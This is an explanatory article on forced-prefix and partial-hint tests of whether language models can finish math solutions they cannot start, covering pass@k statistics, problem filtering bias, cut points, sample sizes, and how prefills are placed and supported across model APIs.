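# Testing whether a language model can finish a solution it cannot start: forced prefixes and partial hints

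## What the test asks and how it is run

A forced-prefix test measures how often a language model can finish a solution that it cannot start. The experimenter takes a problem that the model has failed in every attempt, supplies the first part of a correct solution, and counts how often the model then reaches the right answer. A partial-hint test works the same way but supplies advice instead of the start of a solution. Researchers treat the results as evidence of how much of a skill the model already has. This evidence bears on an open dispute about whether reinforcement learning (RL), the trial-and-error training behind today's reasoning models, teaches new abilities or brings out existing ones.

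*POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) uses Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, and a set of hard problems. A problem entered the set only if the model got it wrong in all 128 attempts, each with room for 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). In one example, n positive numbers are arranged in a circle. Each number is divided by the square root of the sum of its own square and the squares of the next k numbers, and the n results are added up. If n is at least 4k, what is the smallest value that the total can never exceed?

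The prefix gives the first lines of the reference solution, which introduce the quantities, set the goal of finding a lower bound, and propose the sequence 1, x, x², x³ and so on, for some small x. The remaining task is much smaller. As x shrinks towards zero, each of the first n − k terms approaches 1, because each number is much larger than the ones after it. The last k terms approach 0, because their windows wrap round the circle and include the 1 at the start. The total therefore approaches n − k, which is the answer. A full solution must also prove that no sequence gives a total below n − k, but a checker that compares only final answers does not test for this proof.

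Qu and colleagues do not report a success rate for this problem alone. *Reuse your FLOPs* (Setlur, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author with their paper, plots accuracy for individual problems. The researchers gave a model increasingly long portions of a correct solution to each of five problems. Accuracy stayed near zero until the supplied text reached a decisive step (in their worked example, a lemma of Erdős) and then jumped. Because the five problems were hand-picked, the results don't establish how common this effect is.

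### Rollouts, verifiers and pass@k

A language model writes one token at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token based on the text so far, draws one, appends it and repeats. This process works the same way no matter who wrote the earlier text, so an experimenter can write the first few hundred tokens of a solution and let the model continue.

A rollout is one complete attempt by the model, from a given starting text to a final answer. A verifier automatically marks each rollout correct or incorrect. For mathematics, it usually compares the final answer with a stored one, and for code, it runs the program against unit tests. The model's unaided success rate is the share of its rollouts that are correct when it sees only the problem.

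Strictly, a base model has learned only to predict the next token of a very large body of text. Papers on RL often use the term for whatever model the RL starts from, even one already tuned to follow instructions, such as Qwen3-4B-Instruct. For each problem, RL samples a group of rollouts, scores each 1 or 0, and subtracts the group's average score. Rollouts above the average become more likely and those below it less likely. If every rollout in the group fails, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. This is common. When Qu and colleagues ran their model on DAPO-MATH-17K, a widely used training set, it solved fewer than half of the problems even once in 32 attempts. They began supplying prefixes so that the model could learn from such problems, as did Setlur and colleagues, and measuring whether the model could finish from a prefix was a by-product.

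Pass@k, the usual measure of what a model can do in many attempts, is the probability that at least one of k independent rollouts is correct. If each rollout succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with a 1% success rate will usually fail a single attempt, but it has about a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts. Because p is unknown in practice, researchers estimate pass@k by drawing n rollouts, with n well above k, counting the c correct ones, and computing 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k rollouts picked at random from the n are all wrong.

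### The dispute over latent ability

The best-known argument for latent ability uses pass@k. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models before and after RL at increasing values of k. The RL-trained model does better on a single attempt, but the base model's score rises faster with k and overtakes it at moderately large k. Their hypothesis, as summarised by Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, is that the base model already contains all the correct lines of reasoning. On this view, RL makes them more frequent but loses some breadth.

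Wen and colleagues disagree because they consider pass@k a flawed measure. Hard contest problems often have short answers, so a base model given a thousand tries can reach the right one through faulty reasoning. They therefore counted a rollout as a success only if a second model, the judge, also accepted the chain of thought (CoT) that led to the answer, and they called this stricter measure CoT-Pass@K. Under ordinary pass@k, Qwen2.5-32B caught up with DAPO-Qwen-32B, its RL-trained version. Under CoT-Pass@K, the RL-trained model stayed ahead at every k up to 1,024 on the 2024 and 2025 papers of the AIME, an American high-school competition. The gap did not appear on two other problem sets, where the base model did well enough given sufficient attempts, or on a set with many physics questions, where RL brought no improvement. The result also depends on an 8-billion-parameter judge, although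 Wen and colleagues checked doubtful cases by hand. Their programming evidence does not need the judge, since a lucky guess rarely passes unit tests, and there too an RL-trained model kept a lead in plain pass@k on most versions of the benchmark they used.

*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) raises a different objection, using a task invented to exclude the influence of pretraining. Yuan and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 25 string functions with meaningless names such as func_16, then ran RL on problems that nest two of them. Accuracy rose from about 5% to around 30% on nestings of three functions and from 1% to 15% on nestings of four, neither of which the RL included. Fine-tuning on correct solutions to the same two-function problems raised accuracy on nestings of three by less than 1%. Yuan and colleagues suspect that base models catch up at high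 k partly because the usual benchmarks are full of problems they could already solve, which leaves little for them to learn from RL.

How far this counts against Yue and colleagues depends on the definition of "skill". Yuan and colleagues treat a systematic combination of known skills as a new skill. Someone who uses the word only for the single functions could describe the same results as RL bringing out skills the model already had.

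Setlur and Kumar, at Carnegie Mellon University, emphasize the training recipe. They argue that with short token budgets (under 8,192), narrow problem sets and all-or-nothing rewards, RL can raise a model's score by sharpening alone, which means making the base model's likelier solutions even more likely. In their earlier experiments, models trained this way rarely solved harder problems that the base model had missed at a large sampling budget, while training with denser rewards did better. If they are right, both camps may be describing their own training runs accurately.

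### Why zero successes settle so little

All of these pass@k comparisons need some successes. If none of the n samples solves a problem, c is 0 and the estimate is 0 for every k up to n. More failures only lower the upper bound on the success rate. At 95% confidence, that bound is about 2.3% after 128 straight failures and about 0.6% after 512. Even 512 failures can't reliably distinguish a success rate of one in a thousand from one in a trillion.

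Two hypothetical models attempt the circle problem. Model A tries the geometric sequence only once in 100,000 rollouts, but when it does, it finishes correctly nine times in ten. Model B never tries the sequence and could not take the limit if it did. Both will almost certainly score 0 out of 512, and telling them apart by unaided sampling would take something like 100,000 rollouts on this one problem. If the experimenter supplies the sequence, a few dozen rollouts are enough.

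A score of zero also doesn't show that a model can never solve a problem. Setlur and colleagues selected about 1,000 problems on which their Llama-3.1-8B model had a pass@512 of zero, then obtained a correct solution to each by sampling from the same model for longer. Qu and colleagues required 0 correct out of 128 attempts for a problem to enter their hard set, yet the untrained model still has a pass@1 of 0.57% and a pass@16 of 7.42% on that set. So "unsolvable" in this literature often means "rarely solved", and a claim that RL created an ability from nothing needs better support than a series of failed attempts.

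### The procedure

A full version of the test has eight steps.

1. Choose problems that the model fails. Sample many unaided rollouts and keep the problems with no correct one, or almost none. Set a generous token limit, because a rollout that runs out of room mid-argument counts as a failure and makes an easy problem look hard.
2. Obtain a reference solution for each problem. It can come from a person, from a stronger model, or from the tested model itself after long sampling.
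3. Cut each solution at several points, for instance after every tenth of its tokens.
4. Place the resulting prefix in the model's input, in one of the forms described below.
5. Sample the same number of rollouts from every cut point, with the token limit and temperature (the setting for how random the draws are) of the unaided run.
6. Score the rollouts with the verifier from step 1.
7. Run controls. The minimum is a fresh batch of unaided rollouts, a batch with unhelpful text of equal length (the opening of a solution to some other problem will do), and a check on whether the prefix gives the answer away.
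8. Draw the success curve, with the share of the reference solution supplied on the horizontal axis and the success rate on the vertical. The point at zero is the unaided success rate.

Published work tends to shorten this procedure, since its main aim was training. Qu and colleagues tried a few evenly spaced prefixes per problem and kept the shortest one from which the model succeeded at least once. If none worked, they used a random prefix shorter than a quarter of the solution. For their main training runs, Setlur and colleagues cut each solution at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length. Both rules are sensible for building a training set, but neither gives a success curve. Keeping a cut point because the model succeeded there also overstates the model's success rate.

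### Prefills, quoted solutions and hints

A prefill puts the text at the start of the model's own reply, so that the model continues it as if it had written it. Setlur and colleagues print an example for a problem about colouring the corners of a cube black or white, under the rule that a corner whose three neighbours share a colour must have that colour too. The question is followed by the marker that opens the model's turn and then many paragraphs of rambling first-person reasoning, which the model has to continue from the last word. Those paragraphs restate the rule several times, find the two colourings that use a single colour, and reach a contradiction in the first case that mixes colours. The prefill is long but covers little of the solution, so the number of tokens in a prefill can be a poor measure of how much help it gives.

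The experimenter can instead quote the partial solution in the prompt and let the model start the reply in its own words. Qu and colleagues give the model the problem and a "partial response", and tell it to work out which steps the response already contains and then complete it. The model can restate or review the given steps, but it must follow instructions well enough to use them.

A hint gives advice on how to solve the problem without including the opening text of a solution. For the circle problem, it might suggest trying a sequence in which each number is a tiny fraction of the one before. According to Qu and colleagues, several groups have extracted subgoals, plans or abstractions from solutions to use as hints. The model must turn the advice into mathematics by itself, so solving a problem from a hint is generally harder than solving it from a prefix that has already worked out the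 same idea. A statement such as "the model solved it with a fifth of the solution" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what form the help took.

### From finishing to nearly having the skill

Researchers want to infer that a model nearly has a skill if it can finish a solution it cannot start. A model nearly has a skill when it rarely or never shows the skill unaided but shows it reliably after a little help that does not reveal the answer. In the circle problem, this would mean that the model can handle cyclic sums and limits and lacks only the idea of trying a geometric sequence. RL would then only need to make that one rare step more common. But finding that step may be most of the difficulty of a contest problem, and a person who needs to be told it has arguably not solved the problem.

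A high success rate after a prefix can mislead in three main ways. First, the experimenter chose problems the model had failed, but some of those failures were bad luck, and the model would solve those problems on a fresh attempt without help. Second, the prefix may be off-policy text, in a style the model would rarely produce, so the result partly measures how well the model handles an unfamiliar style. Third, the prefix may give away the answer, as the geometric sequence nearly does.

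## Choosing problems, cut points and the number of samples

Some problems are chosen only because the model had bad luck on them. Their number depends on the filter, the rule the experimenter uses to decide that the model cannot solve a problem. Qu and colleagues kept a problem if the model failed all 128 rollouts, and Setlur and colleagues if it failed all 512. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) kept problems that a model had solved at most once in 8 attempts. They were testing whether a model can build on a stronger model's unfinished reasoning, an ability they call guidability.

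A model that solves a problem with probability p per rollout fails n independent rollouts in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. It gets at most one of 8 right with probability (1 − p)^8 + 8p(1 − p)^7. These formulas give the chance that a problem passes each filter:

| True success rate | At most 1 of 8 (Li and Goyal) | 0 of 128 (Qu and colleagues) | 0 of 512 (Setlur and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
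| 20% | 50% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| 10% | 81% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| 1% | 99.7% | 28% | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | over 99.9% | 88% | 60% |

The loosest filter keeps four out of five problems that the model solves 10% of the time. With 128 rollouts, the filter removes those problems but still keeps more than a quarter of the problems that the model solves 1% of the time.

Loose filters take little compute, and strong models fail few problems. Li and Goyal started with 1,507 mathematics questions but had to leave out their five best models, which failed too few of them. They also built a stricter set from the problems that all ten remaining models had failed. A problem that each of the ten had a 10% chance of solving would enter this shared set only about 13% of the time. After a prefix, the models solved 3–9% of the shared set, compared with 20–35% of the sets chosen for each model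 separately. The shared problems are surely harder, but fewer of them are problems that a model could already solve and failed by chance. These two explanations can't be separated without a baseline.

The results of a filter also apply only to the model used for filtering. Setlur and colleagues selected their problems with Llama-3.1-8B but also tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and 512 failures by Llama are weak evidence that Qwen would fail on the same problem.

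### Fresh rollouts as the baseline

When problems are chosen for their low scores, the average score will rise on a second try even without help, because some of the failures were bad luck (regression to the mean). Li and Goyal overlook this when they argue that since a model cannot reliably solve the selected problems alone, "any improvement must come from the help of guiding steers" (the supplied text).

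Suppose that in a pool of 1,000 problems, the model never solves 500, solves 300 with probability 10%, and solves 200 with probability 50%. Keeping only problems with at most one success in 8 rollouts would leave all 500 that the model never solves, about 244 of the 10% group and about 7 of the 50% group. The model's success rate on these 751 problems would be 2.0% in the rollouts used for filtering and 3.7% in fresh rollouts. The increase looks much larger if the experimenter counts solved problems instead of correct rollouts, because 8 fresh rollouts per problem would solve about 19% of the set at least once. An experimenter who sampled those rollouts with a useless prefix could wrongly credit the prefix for all of these solved problems.

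A stricter filter shrinks the effect without removing it. For example, the untrained model scored 0.57% on the hard set of Qu and colleagues. A problem with exactly that success rate passes a 0-of-128 filter 48% of the time, so chance alone could explain why the model occasionally succeeded on problems it had supposedly never solved.

The fix is to discard the filtering rollouts and take the baseline from the fresh unaided batch. The effect of a prefix is then the solve rate with the prefix minus the unaided rate on the same problems. Li and Goyal's published tables start at 20% of the guide's reasoning, where R1-Qwen-7B, for example, solved 10.8% of its set. The model would have solved some of that 10.8% anyway, but without a fresh rate at 0%, that share can't be subtracted.

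Problems that the model solves in the fresh batch should stay in the analysis. Dropping them would again select for problems that the model failed by bad luck, which would make the new baseline too low as well.

### Short token limits and faulty answer keys

Some problems pass the filter for reasons unrelated to the model's skill, and the most common is probably the token limit. If correct rollouts on a problem take between 9,000 and 15,000 tokens and the limit is 8,000, the model will score 0 out of 128, and more samples won't change that. It will score 0 even if it would solve the problem half the time with a higher limit.

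The prefix makes this problem worse. If it contains the first 5,000 tokens of a correct solution and the model may write another 8,000, many continuations will now fit under the limit. The success curve jumps once the rest of the solution fits, which looks just like the effect of a decisive step. To rule this out, the experimenter can raise the limit until few unaided rollouts reach it, and record the share of truncated rollouts at every cut. If truncation falls as success rises, the extra room may fully explain the improvement.

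Qu and colleagues set their 32,000-token limit for this reason. They also found that RL has little difficulty with problems that look hard only because of truncation, since the model learns to shorten its reasoning. Their model solved fewer than half of the DAPO-MATH-17K problems in 32 attempts, but those rollouts were capped at only 16,000 tokens, so some of the failures may be truncations.

Answer keys cause a similar problem. If the stored answer is wrong, or the verifier can't parse a correct answer written in an unusual form, correct rollouts count as failures. Filtering concentrates these cases. If 500 of 10,000 problems are beyond the model and 200 others have a wrong stored answer, the errors make up 2% of the pool but 29% of the 700 selected problems. Li and Goyal reduced the parsing problem by using a second model, DeepSeek-V3, to recheck every mathematical answer that their automatic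 checker had rejected. This doesn't catch wrong stored answers, because the second model also compares against them. A quick way to look for those is to check whether most rollouts on a selected problem agree on the same "wrong" answer. If they do, a person should work the problem.

### Where the reference solution comes from

Qu and colleagues used solutions written by people, which exist for most competition problems. These solutions are usually short and leave out the search that led to them. An idea that took the writer an hour to find may appear in the second line, as the geometric sequence does in the circle problem. The first tenth of a human solution can therefore cover nearly all of what makes the problem difficult.

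A stronger model can supply unlimited solutions that include the search for the answer. Li and Goyal used DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B and QwQ-32B as guides. Using several guides shows whether a result depends on one particular solution. Qwen3-1.7B solved 33% of its problems after openings by DeepSeek-R1 and 26% after openings by Qwen3-235B, but the problem sets differed between guides, so the gap can't be attributed to the guides alone. A cleaner design would give each problem an opening from every guide.

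The correct solutions can also come from the tested model itself, as most did for Setlur and colleagues. If the model's success rate is p, finding a correct rollout takes 1/p rollouts on average, which can require a lot of compute. Their paper prints three of its hard problems and lists a pass@16 of 0.063 for the hardest. This is presumably a percentage, since the paper elsewhere reports a pass@32 below 1% for all three. It would mean about one correct rollout in 25,000.

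A solution found this way proves that the model can succeed unaided, so the test can measure only how rarely the model starts the solution and which part is rare, not whether it can start at all. The method also excludes problems the model would never solve, because the search never finds a reference solution for them. These may be the problems that matter most to the dispute over latent ability, and studying them requires a solution from another source.

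The search may also keep a lucky guess, the problem that led Wen and colleagues to use a judge. The answers to the three printed problems are 3, 29 and 151, which are small enough to guess. Suppose sound reasoning turns up once in 100,000 rollouts and a wrong argument reaches the right answer once in 1,000. A search that stops at the first right answer will then stop at a lucky one 99% of the time, and the "correct" prefix will be the first part of a faulty argument. This percentage rises as sound reasoning becomes rarer. A person or a judge model therefore has to read the solution before it goes into the test.

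The length of the search also shouldn't be used to estimate the baseline, which is the unaided success rate p. If the first success comes at rollout N, the estimate 1/N is biased upward because occasional early successes produce very large values. Its average value is p·ln(1/p)/(1 − p). At a true rate of 0.1%, this is about 0.7%, seven times too high.

### Where to cut

Cutting by share of tokens is the simplest and most common method. Li and Goyal cut at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the guide's reasoning. The method needs no judgement and runs automatically, but a cut can fall in the middle of a formula, and a long prefix may give little help, as in the cube problem.

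Moving each cut to the end of the nearest sentence solves the first of these problems with almost no extra work, but the content of a given share still varies. Li and Goyal moved their cuts this way to keep the text before the break coherent in a companion test, which interrupted a model's own reasoning with a distraction.

To cut by proof step, the experimenter divides the solution into claims and cuts just before and just after each one. In an example from Setlur and colleagues, accuracy jumps at a lemma of Erdős. Cuts at every tenth of the tokens would show only which tenth contains something useful, while cuts just before and after the lemma would show whether the lemma itself made the difference. The drawback is that someone has to decide what the steps are, and should do so before seeing any success rates.

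Long reasoning traces from models are better cut by episode than by proof step, because they do not divide neatly into steps. An episode is a stretch of text with one purpose, such as restating the question, trying an approach, checking a result or giving up on an idea. Li and Goyal observe that their models tend to begin by restating the question and rarely do any substantive work there. A cut at the end of this opening episode makes a good control, because it gives the model text in the right style but almost no help. A cut in the middle of an attempt that is later abandoned starts the model on a wrong approach.

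The range of cuts matters as much as the method. Setlur and colleagues cut between 40% and 80% so that the model would be reasonably accurate from each starting point. Showing that a model nearly has a skill would require shorter prefixes.

A workable default is to cut the solution at every 10% of its tokens, from 0% to 90%, and move each cut to the end of a sentence. If the success rate jumps between two cuts, the experimenter can add more cuts around the jump, placed by proof step or episode, and draw new samples from them. It helps to report the number of tokens supplied as well as the percentage, since 10% might mean 60 tokens of a human proof or 2,000 tokens of a model's reasoning.

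### What makes a prefix correct

So far a "correct" prefix has meant the first part of a correct solution. A more general definition would be useful, for instance to judge the opening of a failed rollout. Ni, Inala and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Math Reasoning from Self-Sampled Correct and Partially-Correct Solutions*, wanted to call a prefix partially correct if some continuation turns it into a correct solution, but they point out that every prefix would then qualify, because one can always append a complete correct solution. Limiting the length of the continuation prevents this, but searching through all the continuations under the limit requires far too much computation.

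Ni and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-Neo, an early open model, to answer school mathematics questions with short Python programs that run straight from top to bottom. Because the programs have this form, each one has a definite state after every line, which is the set of values its variables hold, regardless of their names. They count a prefix as partially correct if its state exactly matches the state at some point in a solution already known to be correct, or in a prefix already accepted.

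Suppose a customer buys three pens at £4 each and gets £2 off. The known solution computes 3 × 4 = 12 and then 12 − 2 = 10. A program that begins with 4 + 4 + 4 reaches the same state, {12}, and counts as partially correct. One that begins with 4 + 4 reaches {8}, which the known solution never reaches, so the rule rejects it even though adding 4 and subtracting 2 would give the right answer. Ni and colleagues accept that their rule is conservative because a matching state guarantees that a reasonable continuation exists.

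Ordinary mathematical prose has no such state to compare, so the best available guarantee is that the prefix comes from a solution that someone has checked to the end. The prefix may still be a poor one, because a correct solution can start badly and recover. In one problem studied by Setlur and colleagues, more than half of the prefixes mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, although the model moved away from that approach during training.

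A stronger model can provide a partial check on whether a prefix is good. If it solves the problem less often from the prefix than from the bare question, the prefix is probably misleading, and the tested model's failure from that point is little evidence that it can't finish a solution. The tested model can't be used for this check, because calling a prefix good when that model succeeds from it would assume what the test is supposed to measure.

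### How many rollouts to sample

After 64 failures in 64 rollouts, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/64), or about 4.6%. After 8 failures in 8, it is 31%. A useful approximation for n failures in a row is 3/n, so ruling out a 1% success rate takes about 300 rollouts. Sixty-four are enough to tell a problem that the model solves half the time from one that it almost never solves. They are not enough for finer distinctions, as the approximate 95% intervals show:

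| Correct of 64 | Measured rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.5% | 6.5% to 23% |
| 32 | 50% | 38% to 62% |

A test with 100 problems, ten starting points per problem and 64 rollouts from each starting point needs 64,000 rollouts. With a limit of 32,000 tokens per rollout, that is up to about 2 billion tokens. Few groups will want to generate that many for a measurement, so most will have to choose between more problems and more rollouts per problem.

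To estimate an average over problems more precisely, it usually helps more to add problems than to add rollouts per problem. Suppose we sample 64 rollouts on each of 100 problems at some cut, and the model always solves half of the problems and never solves the other half. The average is 50%, and treating the 6,400 rollouts as independent gives a standard error of 0.6 percentage points. But all the rollouts on a problem have the same outcome, so there are effectively only 100 observations, and the standard error is 5 points. It would still be 5 points with a thousand rollouts per problem.

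Resampling by problem, a form of the bootstrap, gives valid confidence intervals here. The experimenter draws 100 problems at random from the original 100, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each drawn problem keeps all its rollouts at every cut, including the unaided ones. The experimenter computes the average curve for each of several thousand such draws and takes the range containing the middle 95% of the results. The same method works for designs with several reference solutions per problem. In one of the sets used by Li and Goyal, 134 guiding solutions belong to only 94 problems, so the sample size for the interval is 94.

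Rollouts per problem matter more for the shape of the curve, because the average can hide what happens on each problem. If ten problems each go from 0% to 100% success at a single decisive step, and those steps are spread evenly along the solutions, the average curve is close to a straight line. A reader could conclude that every bit of extra text helps a little, which is false for all ten problems. Setlur and colleagues avoided this by plotting their five problems separately. With a hundred problems, the experimenter can plot thin individual lines behind the average, or a histogram of where each curve first passes 50%.

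### The error in looking for one success

The length of the shortest prefix from which the model succeeds at least once can be due entirely to chance, so it is not a reliable measure of how close the model was to solving a problem.

Suppose that prefixes don't help with some problem, so the success rate is 1% without a prefix and 1% at each of five cuts. With 32 rollouts per cut, the probability of at least one success in the 160 rollouts is 1 − 0.99^160, or 80%, so the rule will report a "sufficient" prefix for about 80% of such problems. It also chooses short prefixes more often, with the first cut chosen 28% of the time, the second 20% and the fifth only 8%, which makes it look as if many of the problems needed only a short hint. The success rate measured at the chosen cut averages 3.6%, more than three times the true rate.

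The rule can misplace the model's difficulty even when there is a real effect. Suppose the decisive step lies between the second and third cuts, and the success rate is 1% before it and 50% after it. The rule will still choose one of the first two cuts 47% of the time, which places the difficulty too early. More sampling makes this error more likely, raising its probability to 92% with 128 rollouts per cut.

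Qu and colleagues use this rule to build training data. The error matters less there, because a badly chosen prefix wastes computing time but isn't used to draw conclusions about the model's abilities. They need a prefix from which RL training will sometimes produce a correct answer, and they draw 8 rollouts per problem at each visit. If the true success rate from the prefix is 1%, a visit produces at least one correct rollout about 8% of the time.

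For a measurement, a threshold well above the unaided success rate is better. If the rule requires at least 4 successes in 32 samples, a problem with a 1% success rate at every cut has only about a 0.14% chance of passing at least one of the five cuts. The experimenter should then sample a new batch at the chosen cut and report the success rate from that batch alone.

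## Where the partial solution is placed and whose style it is in

The experimenter also has to decide where in the model's input to put the partial solution, which can change the success rate even if the wording stays the same. The style can change it too, because a model may handle a mathematician's terse lines worse than the same idea in its own words.

### Four places for the same lines

Reasoning models work through a problem in a reasoning section and then write a visible reply, with special markers between the two. Suppose the partial solution to the circle problem reads: "Let the numbers be 1, x, x² and so on, for a small positive x. Consider the total as x tends to 0."

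If the partial solution opens the visible reply, a reasoning model continues as if it had finished thinking and begun to write up its answer. It tends to push the argument forward and has little opportunity to go back and search. This placement matters less for a model like Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which does all its working in the reply.

If the lines open the reasoning section, the model continues from them as if it had written them itself. It can test the sequence for small n, question it or drop it before it writes its reply. Li and Goyal put their guides' text at the start of this section, before the tested model had written anything.

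If the user's message quotes the lines, as in the work of Qu and colleagues, the model can ignore them and may fail only for that reason. If a hint such as "try numbers that shrink very fast" replaces the lines, the model has to write down the sequence and think of taking the limit by itself.

An experiment on much simpler tasks suggests how much placement can matter. Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Choices, Failed Sequences*, tested Qwen3.5-27B on 96 multiplication problems and 96 questions asking for the noun that fits a definition, each with eight candidate answers. These are the numbers of correct answers when the model wrote the whole answer at once and when it built the answer one character per request:

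| How the model wrote the answer | Multiplication | Nouns |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answer in one response | 94 of 96 | 91 of 96 |
| One character per request, with the answer so far given as information in the prompt | 14 of 96 | 27 of 96 |
| One character per request, with the answer so far placed in the model's own reply | 94 of 96 | 0 of 96 |

Lai and colleagues point out that the requests differed in other ways too, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of placement. The partial answers were also a few characters long and came from the model itself, so results may differ for partial proofs. But the same format did no harm on one task and ruined results on the other, so an experimenter can't assume that a format that works for algebra also works for, say, code.

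### Template errors and a test that catches them

A chat template is the code that turns a list of messages into the single string of tokens that the model reads. By default, it treats every message as complete, so it puts an end marker after the prefix and opens a new reply. The model then treats a two-line prefix as a finished answer and starts the solution over. On Huawei Cloud, which hosts open models, two settings in the OpenAI-compatible interface prevent this. Setting continue_final_message to true leaves the last message open, and setting add_generation_prompt to false leaves out the marker for a new reply.

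The reasoning section creates more opportunities for error. Some templates insert its opening marker automatically, so if the prefix also begins with the marker, the prompt will contain it twice. Others insert an empty reasoning section when thinking is off, so any text after it becomes part of the visible reply. Text can also disappear without an error. According to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, the company's API (the interface through which programs call its models) ignores reasoning that a developer sends back from an earlier turn. A partial solution placed there never reaches the model, and the experimenter unknowingly measures the unaided success rate again.

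A prefix that ends in a space can also cause problems. Many tokenizers attach a space to the word that follows it, so the model is forced to continue with a word that lacks its usual space, which it has rarely seen in training. Removing the final space or passing token IDs instead of text solves this.

The model's own rollouts provide a good test for all of these errors. One can take problems that the model solves about half the time, cut its unaided rollouts after 500 tokens whether or not they succeeded, and feed the openings back as prefixes. Averaged over the model's own openings X, P(success | X) equals P(success), so the average success rate should match the unaided rate. This requires the same sampling settings and total token limit, and rollouts shorter than 500 tokens must keep their original result. With 1,000 rollouts in each arm on the same problems, the standard error of the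 difference is about 2 percentage points, so a fall from 50% to 40% would point to a formatting error.

If the same openings are then quoted in the user's message instead of prefilled, any difference in results comes from the new position and the instruction that goes with it, because the text and its author haven't changed.

### Which providers allow it

An experimenter who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can put text anywhere. Through an API, the options depend on the provider, and they have narrowed quickly for Anthropic's Claude models. In October 2025, Anthropic's *Prefill Claude’s response* still recommended prefilling for controlling output, but only with extended thinking off. According to Anthropic's *Claude API errors*, Claude 4.6 and all later models reject a request that ends with a prefilled reply.

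At the end of November 2026, the model list in Anthropic's *Create a Message* included only three models older than 4.6. Anthropic had scheduled Sonnet 4.5 to retire on 30 November 2026 and Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027. The third, Haiku 4.5, already has a successor, Haiku 5.5, on which prefills can cause an error, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*. The one exception to the ban on prefills is that, after some refusals, a developer may pass the partial reply to another model to finish. The text must be exactly what the first model wrote, so a developer can't use this to supply a reference solution.

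Anthropic also locks the reasoning section. No setting returns the raw reasoning, according to Anthropic's *Thinking*. Developers receive an encrypted copy of the full text, with or without a summary written by a different model. If they put their own words into an empty reasoning block, the API ignores those words and restores the original from the encrypted copy. Editing the reasoning in the latest reply causes an error.

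DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, offers both kinds of prefill as beta features. Its *Chat Prefix Completion (Beta)* describes how to supply the start of a reply for the model to complete. Its *Chat Completions API* adds a field for the reasoning before that reply. This field works only when the prefix option is on.

Companies that host other developers' models set their own rules for prefixes. SiliconFlow accepts them for models without a reasoning section, and for the Qwen3 family only with reasoning turned off. It does not accept them for the DeepSeek R1 series. Its page says that enable_thinking=true turns reasoning off, which is probably a misprint. Anyone using the setting should check which section the text ends up in.

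| Model and route | Start of the visible reply | Inside the reasoning section |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights on own hardware | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek's own API | Yes, in beta | Yes, in beta |
| Qwen3 on SiliconFlow | With reasoning off | No |
| Claude 4.5 models | With thinking off | No |
| Claude 4.6 and later | No | No |

Third-party summaries go out of date quickly. LiteLLM is a library that gives many APIs a common interface, and its guide *Pre-fix Assistant Messages* lists DeepSeek, Mistral and Anthropic as accepting prefixes. No recent Claude model accepts them, so the Mistral entry needs checking too.

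### Testing a closed model

With current Claude models, the only remaining options are to quote the partial solution or give a hint. If the model fails when given a quoted solution, that is only weak evidence that it can't finish the solution, because nobody outside the company can read the raw reasoning to see whether the model tried to use it. Comparisons with open models are also unfair if the open model gets a prefill and the closed one gets a quotation. Quoting the solution to both fixes this, and also running the open model with a prefill shows how much its score depends on the format. If the open model solves 40% of the problems from a prefill and 25% from a quotation, the closed model's score from a quotation may be too low by a similar amount, although the effect could differ between the two models.

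The experimenter can't obtain a prefix in the closed model's own reasoning style either, since the summary comes from a different model. Asking for the reasoning in the visible reply may not work, because the API for several recent Claude models may refuse the request and label it an attempt to extract reasoning. Even a prompt like "continue this reasoning aloud" could trigger the refusal. A script that checks only final answers would count the refusal as a failure to solve the problem, so the experimenter should record refusals separately.

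Token counts are more useful because Anthropic bills for all reasoning tokens, including those it doesn't show. Subtracting the visible reply's token count from the billed output gives a rough length for the hidden reasoning. If a quoted prefix doubles that length, the extra thinking may explain part of the improvement.

Sampling temperature is another constraint, because the newer Claude models accept only the default. To match them with an open model sampled at 0.6, the experimenter has to change the open model's temperature.

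### Unfamiliar style can hide a skill or imitate one

A model normally fills its reasoning section with long passages of doubts and checks. If the experimenter puts three terse lines written by a human there, the model has to continue from text it would almost never write itself. It may copy the terse style and stop checking its work. If it then fails, the unfamiliar style may be the cause, and the model might have finished easily from the same idea in its own words.

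The opposite error is also possible. If the tested model usually answers briefly and the prefix comes from a reasoning model, phrases such as "wait, let me check that" may lead the tested model to think for longer and verify each step. This could raise its success rate even if the prefix contained nothing useful about the problem.

Direct evidence on either effect is thin. A proper test would change the style of a correct prefix while keeping its content fixed. Li and Goyal's experiments come closest, but they changed both at once. In those experiments, models sometimes rejected correct reasoning from a stronger model, even when it already contained the answer, and gave a wrong answer instead. This would happen if the models detected that the text was not their own and relied on it less. But models also abandon correct steps of their own, and without a version of the same reasoning in the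 tested model's own words, the experiments can't show whether the foreign style made rejection more likely. A model did no better with text from the larger model it had learned from, so familiarity didn't obviously help.

Their companion test gives better evidence about where text goes. Li and Goyal took questions that a model could solve, cut its correct reasoning at some point, and inserted the start of the same model's reasoning about a different question. The inserted text was therefore entirely in the model's own style. On mathematics questions that all 15 models had solved in 8 out of 8 attempts, the models still reached the right answer 74.9% of the time on average. The differences between models were large, and the model with the best mathematics scores had one of the worst results:

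| Model | Average score on mathematics benchmarks | Correct after the interruption |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59.9% | 98.4% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 64.6% | 73.5% |
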